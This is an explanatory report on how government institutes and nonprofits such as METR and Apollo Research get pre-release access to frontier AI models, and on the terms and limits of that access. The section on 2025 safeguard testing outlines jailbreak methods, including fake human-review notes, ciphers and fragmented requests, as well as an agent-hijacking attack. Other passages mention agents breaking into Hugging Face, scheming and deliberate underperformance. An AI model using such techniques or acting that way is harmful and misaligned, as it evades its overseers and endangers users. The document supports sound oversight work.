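# Government safety institutes and independent nonprofits as recipients of pre-release AI model access

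## What is pre-release access, and who has been given it?

Pre-release access is permission for an outside body to test an AI model before the public can use it. Companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for dangerous abilities before they release it, and since 2023 some of them have also let outsiders do so. Some recipients are government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are private bodies. The best known are METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research, which was a nonprofit until 2026.

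A typical test starts when the developer has finished, or nearly finished, training the model. The developer gives the tester a connection to the model, and the tester uses it to run prepared tasks, such as answering questions about handling pathogens or breaking into a simulated computer network. For longer tasks, the tester builds a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and act over many steps. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation, and read the transcripts to see whether a failure came from a lack of ability, a refusal, or a technical fault. They report to the developer, who decides about the release. Often the public sees only a few paragraphs in the system card, the developer's document on a model's tests and risks.

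A developer's own tests may well be better than outsiders' tests, because its staff know the model best and need nobody's permission to test it, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are. The company would also lose out if bad results delayed the launch, and it chooses which results to publish. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that independent testing guards against selective reporting, can find blind spots in a company's methods, and can correct false alarms.

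The developer Anthropic makes a similar case in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. The public must then trust the tester instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the tester saw enough and is free to say what it found.

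### How deep the access goes

"Access" can mean a few days with a chat interface or months inside the company. Charnock and colleagues split it into three dimensions: access to the model itself, information about the model, and time. With black-box access to the model, the tester can only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access includes some of the internals and allows fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own data. White-box access covers everything, including the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. Information about the model covers its training data, the set-up in which it will run, its safeguards and the developer's internal test results.

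The paper builds three access levels from these and matches them to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code calls for developers who sign it to give outside testers "appropriate" access, but doesn't define this in detail.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer tells the tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including a version without refusals; read its written reasoning; switch filters on and off | The model's standing instructions, the dual-use topics in its training data, its safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
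| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, and see the probabilities behind its choice of words | Also how the developer ran its internal tests, and the settings the model runs with | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Actual arrangements have fallen short of even the lowest row. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had one week each. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days for testing. They worked from public documents, so private arrangements may have been more generous.

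Extensive access of one kind does not make up for limited access of another. A tester with only a week has no time to read a thick file of internal results, and even a tester with the whole file may miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) if they have only black-box access.

Shallow access can hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a model can write working attack code for a common type of server, but succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. A tester with the version meant for customers can't discover this, because the model refuses every time. The developer then supplies a safeguards-off version, a copy with its refusals or filters reduced, which attempts the task. In 100 attempts, the tester has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.905), and may well conclude that the model is incapable. A criminal who gets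 round the safeguards after release and makes 5,000 attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. More time would have let the tester run more attempts or build a better scaffold. Grey-box access would have let the tester use the probabilities behind the model's words to estimate how often rare outcomes occur without having to observe one, and use fine-tuning to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting does not reveal.

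The early test of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, had this limit. METR, then a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called ARC Evals, did not have the final version and did not fine-tune the model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a caveat from the time that ARC would have to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could make "a reliable judgment" of the launched model's risky capabilities. A reassuring result therefore could not have settled whether the launched model had such capabilities, though this doesn't show that the test missed anything.

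The taxonomy covers tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, but by autumn 2026 part of the debate had shifted to the company developing the model. Outsiders had often received only the final version, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught that summer's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The paper recommends embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for a period with access to internal systems and staff. Apollo was preparing to offer this service, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing holds regardless. An embedded evaluator has "employee-level access" when their access roughly equals that of the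 developer's own risk staff, with stated exceptions.

Access usually comes with limits on what the tester may pass on. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement, is a contract in which the tester promises to keep specified information secret. A security clearance is a government's decision, after background checks, that a person may handle classified material. Redaction is the removal of information, either from an evaluator's report at the request of the developer or a government, or by a developer from its own documents. For example, for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a version of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report with five passages that the public version lacks. In the review, METR tries to mark where its conclusions draw on evidence that readers cannot see.

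### The main testers

The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It describes itself as "a startup in government" and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. It began pre-release testing of models in the winter of 2023–24. Its first technical results, published in May 2024, covered models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, their ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. UK AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, and METR has built its own platform on it.

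CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST established it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an order from President Biden. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and turned its focus to "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* covers a September 2026 presidential order that told agencies to drop the words "artificial intelligence". The centre was then renamed again, and by November NIST's website had replaced its old page with *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre's May 2026 agreements and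 most writing about it use the name CAISI.

The centre answers to the commerce secretary. NIST also charges it with representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an odd duty for a body that looks for faults in American models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the official release in EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had no permanent legal standing at that date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*; lawmakers had drafted bills to provide it, but Congress had passed none.

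METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) separated from ARC around the end of 2023 and is now an independent nonprofit with its own board. It mostly measures how far models can carry out long tasks on their own and speed up AI research, and it reviews developers' claims about the risks. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its published list of tests marks some entries "Partnership" and others "No company involvement", such as those on the Chinese DeepSeek models, which anyone can download. A partnership does not necessarily mean pre-release access. METR's entry for GPT-4o dates from August 2024, three months after OpenAI released that model, and the list alone does not show when METR first had access to it.

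Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developers do not want. It was founded in May 2023, according to the company Luthien, and at first worked under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends a project its legal status. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits for its owners but names a public purpose in its charter. It has taken money from investors and is building monitoring products to sell. It reserves one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and has a mandate to put the mission first. The label "nonprofit evaluator" therefore fits Apollo's earlier tests but not its work since the change.

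Other recipients include the nonprofits Transluce and SecureBio and the commercial firms Goodfire and Faculty.

The UK and US institutes have had access through voluntary agreements, which no law requires developers to make or keep. The closest the United States came to a requirement was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to share safety data with the federal government but not to provide models for testing. President Trump revoked it within hours of taking office in January 2025. METR and Apollo have also tested unreleased models only when developers chose to give them access.

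### Timeline, 2023 to November 2026

- **March 2023:** METR, still under its old name, publishes an account of its tests of GPT-4 and of Anthropic's Claude.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the US institute comes into being.
- **February 2024:** UK AISI reports that it has begun testing models before release.
- **August 2024:** The US institute signs its first access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on the 29th according to EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, a wiki page.
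- **November and December 2024:** The two institutes publish joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.
- **June 2025:** The US institute becomes CAISI.
- **January 2026:** Apollo Research announces its change into a public benefit corporation.
- **May 2026:** CAISI adds agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Microsoft announces a similar one with UK AISI, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. METR publishes a study of how far models could act against their makers inside four companies, which 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.
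- **September 2026:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Six companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, sign a White House accord that includes a pledge to use independent auditors or evaluators.
- **15 October 2026:** Anthropic announces employee-level access for METR; CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* puts the team at six people.
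- **16 November 2026:** OpenAI signs agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, according to what each assessment needs. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.

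## On what terms do the UK and US institutes get unreleased models?

Developers supply unreleased models to both institutes voluntarily. The British government has published several of its memoranda with AI companies. CAISI does not appear to have published any of its agreements, so outsiders know their terms mainly from press releases.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The US institute signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do but is usually not legally enforceable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes both as non-binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release.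 It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the UK institute.

The two governments had already agreed to develop tests together, in a memorandum that the Department of Commerce announced in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes an early result, the joint test of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. When NIST announced the 2024 agreements, it did not say which models counted as "major", how long before release the institute would get them, or what would happen if a company withheld one.

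CAISI had renegotiated both agreements by May 2026. In its announcement that month, the centre attributed the change to directives from the commerce secretary and to America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy for the industry. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI did not say which terms had changed. The institute had presented the work in 2024 as safety research that built on President Biden's executive order, but in 2026 CAISI spoke of national security, voluntary improvements to products, and the government's understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The same tests could serve both purposes, but the new one may affect which tests CAISI runs and who in government reads the results.

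The 5 May announcement also added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to at least five developers. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, and they allow testing in classified settings. Developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with safeguards off. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes from national security specialists across government.

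CAISI reported more than 40 completed evaluations. Some involved advanced models that were still unreleased, but CAISI did not say how many, how long it had to test each one, or whether any result changed a release. Its announcement mentions tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", then gives the number of "such evaluations", which could include all three. The count could also include tests that needed no agreement, such as CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek's downloadable models.

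Neither the original agreements nor the renegotiated versions appear to be public, so some of their terms are unknown. The announcements show that companies often hand over versions with safeguards off, but not whether they have promised to. It is also unclear how much notice a company must give before it withdraws, and whether CAISI needs a company's consent to publish. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which makes the question of consent more important.

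### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

In June 2026 President Trump created a second route for the government to see models early. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the country's electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (which defends civilian networks) to design it within 60 days. They had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST (CAISI's parent agency), but NIST was not in charge.

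The process starts with a classified set of benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which would include finding and exploiting flaws in software. Officials use the benchmarks to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly bars reading Section 3 as authorising a mandatory licence or permit.

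The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not explicitly classify the threshold. Even so, outsiders have not seen it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) calls the threshold classified and notes that the order does not publicly define a covered model. A developer can learn its own model's status by asking, and officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the public cannot tell which models should have gone through the process.

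Under the order, the preview can last up to 30 days and ends when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports often describe the preview as taking place up to 30 days before release. The order sets no minimum length, and its 30-day maximum contains 20 to 22 working days, which is about as long as the shortest test that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

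It also covers less than CAISI's agreements, which include chemical and biological risks as well as cyber ones. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet a threshold based on cyber capabilities, so the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to test it before release.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outside expert can catch errors. It proposes that research centres with long-term government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The Federation concedes that adding an assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable.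 Time may be the harder constraint, because the assessor would probably have to share the 30 days.

The administration met its deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, it may have changed little for companies already working with CAISI. A company that missed the briefing would not have known the terms when deciding whether to take part.

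In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it shortly before the article appeared. He called the process "productive".

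There is a case for some secrecy. Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. That knowledge could help with both cyber attack and defence, and a government would want to keep it private. This is a good reason to withhold the test questions and many of the results, but a weaker reason to withhold the list of participating companies, the legal basis of the programme or the confidentiality terms.

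In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested this information from four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) seek the full text of the framework, the names of companies that were taking part or that officials had considered, and the legal authority for it. The group sued on 1 September to enforce the requests, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government is applying the framework in secret under "unknown legal authorities". The administration could answer much of this allegation by publishing the text.

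### The British memoranda

Britain has been more open than the US about its agreements, at least at the political level. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses UK AISI, has published memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). All three are voluntary and not legally binding.

The UK government's memoranda with three AI companies differ in their commitments on models. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, which runs for 36 months, the company is to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* contains a looser commitment, under which collaboration "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI and setting up a programme to share technical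 information. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* also covers matters that have little to do with testing, such as support for start-ups and data on how people use Anthropic's models at work.

Even "priority technical access" is a vague promise. A company could honour it with a week's use of a finished model or with months of work on early versions and their safeguards. The phrase also doesn't specify who gets access after UK AISI. The memoranda cover more than model testing, and ministers also want investment and useful products from the companies, which gives them other reasons to stay on good terms.

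The memoranda are also "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so stricter contracts, for example on confidentiality, may exist alongside them. Anthropic has written of testing under its "respective agreements" with the two institutes, but the text of those agreements does not appear to be public. The published memoranda may therefore not cover what UK AISI must keep secret or when a developer has to deliver a model.

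UK AISI announced a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The memorandum provides for shared data and joint publications, and builds on two years of work together that included model testing. The first topics include AI's economic effects and ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs that its aims differ from its developers'. This gives UK AISI's researchers regular contact with the company between launches, though joint research is different from testing a model before its release.

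### What the institutes did with their access in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the most detailed public account of this kind of work. Much of it describes a UK AISI project to attack the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's products for biological harm. This work began in May 2025 and continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites and software for its user, and the August launch of the model GPT-5.

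Besides the model's own refusals, OpenAI used separate models to monitor for dangerous content, and it could ban accounts that set off too many warnings. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards that work for a wide range of forbidden requests.

OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, so the testers could attack them while they were still easy to change. It also supplied versions of its models with the safeguards turned off. It shared its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse, so the testers knew what the safeguards were supposed to catch. They could also read the monitoring models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it reaches a decision, which helped them find weaknesses faster. OpenAI switched off selected defences so the testers could study one layer at a time, and switched off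 account bans so they could continue after attempts that would have got an ordinary user banned.

UK AISI attacked a prototype in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it between them. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on what the testers found. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system, found both by hand and with automated attacks. Others described faults in how OpenAI had set up the product, which let harmful inputs or outputs bypass the moderation system.

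OpenAI responded by correcting the configuration faults, changing how it enforced some policies, and further training some of its classifiers (models that sort content into safe and unsafe). It also used UK AISI's jailbreaks as a test set to measure whether the monitoring had improved. OpenAI does not say how many of the reports led to a fix, or which fixes it made before the launches.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, universal jailbreaks against the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and eventually banned a real attacker. This is a real improvement, but universal jailbreaks still existed, and the defence relied partly on catching people while they searched for one. An attacker who spread the attempts over many accounts might be harder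 to catch, which OpenAI's description does not address.

CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. It found two new security flaws. At first it thought other protections made them useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in the material an agent reads take over its behaviour. The combined attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it, but the product was already in use when CAISI broke into it, so early access did not prevent the exposure.

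*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes similar work with both institutes. They tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection from none to full, along with documents on the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and lists of specific prohibited requests. It also let the testers see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a small change to a prompt had brought an attack closer to success, even if the attack was still blocked.

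Some of the weaknesses the institutes found were simple. Testers could get past an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. Other attacks hid requests in ciphers or split harmful text into harmless-looking fragments. One universal jailbreak encoded conversations so effectively that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single fault. The institutes also built software that improved attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

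These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to include and had an interest in presenting the projects as successes. The institutes did not publish a competing version. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given the institute non-public tools and details of safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' posts for the rest. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same. Even so, the companies admitted specific and sometimes embarrassing faults, which makes it credible that the tests were serious.

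The documented access to safeguards was deep, but it is less clear whether the institutes could examine the models themselves as thoroughly. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* lists training data among the things the companies shared, but neither company's post mentions it. The posts also don't mention letting the institutes fine-tune a model or inspect its activations.

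### What the institutes cannot do

Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. The British memoranda are not binding, and the announced American agreements depend on the companies' cooperation. Past cooperation does not guarantee future access. Anthropic, which had shared a great deal with UK AISI in 2025, kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

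The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has published legal powers to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to do so, as *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, points out. But the paper adds that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. That reluctance is the best argument for the voluntary approach, since a company may show more of its weaknesses to a partner who helps to repair them than to an official who could penalise it. The 2025 projects fit that argument, although they can't show what the same companies would have handed over under a legal duty.

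RUSI also doubts that access in the United States is entirely voluntary. Companies want government contracts, and a good relationship with security agencies can help win them. A company that has fallen out with Washington may find it hard to refuse a request. This pressure can get CAISI a model, but it gives CAISI no right to rely on if the administration loses interest.

The institutes cannot set the length of testing either. None of the published terms guarantees a minimum period, and the 30 days in the executive order are a maximum. The developer sets the launch date and decides when the model is ready to share, so if training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, the testers are likely to lose time. They can ask for longer or warn that their results are incomplete, but the developer may launch anyway.

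The institutes also cannot block a release. They can report a dangerous capability or a broken safeguard to the developer, as they did in 2025, but the developer decides whether to release the model. The US government has other powers to restrict a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5. RUSI reports that Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. Lutnick used export controls on national security grounds, after a dispute over a possible jailbreak. CAISI is part of his department, so its findings could inform a similar order, but he would make the decision.

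## On what terms do METR, Apollo Research and other nonprofits get them?

METR describes its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as "informal pilots" of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. It says they were not independent audits because it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It adds that nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform the decision to launch, and that it lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

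Confidentiality was probably the most serious of these problems, because a tester with no right to disclose may find something alarming and be able to tell only the company. When access is poor, the tester can at least say so, and readers can give the result less weight. METR published an account of the two tests in March 2023, but under the confidentiality terms it would have needed the companies' consent. It later said that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments on access, and that it did not yet have them.

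### OpenAI's contracts in 2025

By November 2025 OpenAI had a more settled system, and it published extracts from its contracts with testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. Some organisations run their own experiments on early versions of a model, others review the company's methods, and specialists in fields such as biology try the model on realistic tasks and report how much it helped.

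OpenAI normally gave testers a model it considered ready for the public, and gave deeper access only where the test required it. For GPT-5, testers working on cyber and biological risks got versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, which helped them tell whether it was underperforming on purpose.

OpenAI had reviewers, including METR, assess its methods for testing gpt-oss, its downloadable models, because few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the main experiment. In that experiment, OpenAI fine-tuned the models for harmful purposes to see how dangerous they became. OpenAI published which of the reviewers' recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest, which is more disclosure than most pre-release tests offer.

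All testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. OpenAI said it did this to protect confidential information and check the facts. The contract extract requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication or disclosure but does not limit the grounds for refusal, so OpenAI could also refuse for other reasons. It did approve reports by METR on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on o1.

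The definition of confidential information covered the outputs of any "non-public" model, including versions and snapshots that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date. If a tester found deceptive behaviour in an early version, and OpenAI trained the model further and released only the later version, the tester would still need permission to publish the early version's outputs, even though they might be the best evidence of how the problem arose.

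A second extract made the agreement's own terms confidential, so a tester under that contract could not freely tell readers what it had promised. A third, looser extract let most confidentiality duties expire after two years, except for trade secrets, and let researchers publish results from the publicly released version without approval. OpenAI called the extracts illustrative and did not say who had signed which. It offered to pay every tester, but some declined payment.

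Pre-release testing of individual models continued alongside the newer arrangements. METR's *Updates* list summaries of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark under the developers' system cards.

### Reviews of a company's own risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic began giving METR a different kind of access, letting it examine the company's argument that its models were safe. To review Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk (the danger that a model might covertly undermine the people using it), METR received both the full and redacted drafts, so it could see what would be withheld from the public (METR, 2025). METR (2025) reports that Anthropic also supplied existing internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees.

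METR repeated the exercise in early 2026 with the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised that report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) also assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including scope. Such reviews can reveal weak reasoning and unjustified secrecy, but they start from evidence the company chose to assemble.

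### How METR made the Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026 METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that these companies were using internally. The assessment did not depend on a product launch, so it could cover models that the companies might never release to the public.

The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.

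METR then wrote a private report for each company, which the company read before deciding which non-public information METR could disclose. The company could remove evidence or have METR anonymize it. It could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its information for the report.

METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made small edits in response, for accuracy or to add information. METR considered this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

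Because a company could leave the process without the public knowing, readers can infer less from the list of participants. The four companies that completed the process knew they had this option, and the public can't tell whether a fifth used it after reading an unwelcome private report.

METR's notes on redactions were incomplete too. It mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. If a company removed two of six examples behind a claim and METR thought the other four were enough, the reader would see four examples and no note. METR says companies did remove interesting supporting details that its notes don't mention. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, partly to preserve its working relationships with them.

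METR was open about all this and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The companies could shape the evidence but could not stop METR from publishing a conclusion they disliked. Under its 2025 contracts, OpenAI could shape the evidence and also block publication of conclusions it disliked.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day to match the commitment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, gives the fullest early description of the idea. The evaluators would have employee-level access, so they could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. They could then check whether the company was keeping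 its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic noted that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On 15 October Anthropic set out three tiers of access. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish in the negotiations that came before. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights after the review.

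Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluator may challenge them in public. The third tier, which in October included only METR, has similar publication rights and adds employee-level access. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was at an earlier stage, and Anthropic had begun talks with Hugging Face.

METR's team of six has Anthropic computers and office space as well as access to internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This could matter as much as the computers, because the team may hear in conversation about problems it would not have known to ask about.

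The evaluators do not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic intends to share architecture details, after internal approval, where a risk assessment needs them. METR's team also works separately from METR researchers on other Anthropic projects, who cannot see its work.

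Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in categories that Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes as "narrow, predefined". METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic selects its evaluators, though it says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it for money or operations.

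### METR's own conditions

METR published its own conditions on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. As Reuters summarised them, developers should allow private interviews with staff and let evaluators publish promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic's third tier comes close to meeting the condition on redactions and is harder to judge on the others. Anthropic's employees have broad permission to talk to METR, but that doesn't mean they can do so without their managers knowing, as a worried employee would need to. A ban on vetoes doesn't guarantee prompt publication, because a company can take a long time over redactions.

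METR also made a more demanding proposal for assessing whether unreleased models were misaligned, meaning whether they pursued aims their developers did not intend. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. This includes training code, which usually reveals much about a model's architecture. Anthropic's exclusion could therefore hinder such research, depending on how readily the company grants exceptions.

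### What the redaction rules meant in practice

METR published three reports on Anthropic within three weeks of the October announcement, and none came from the embedded team. The reports show how much the terms of access could vary at a single company.

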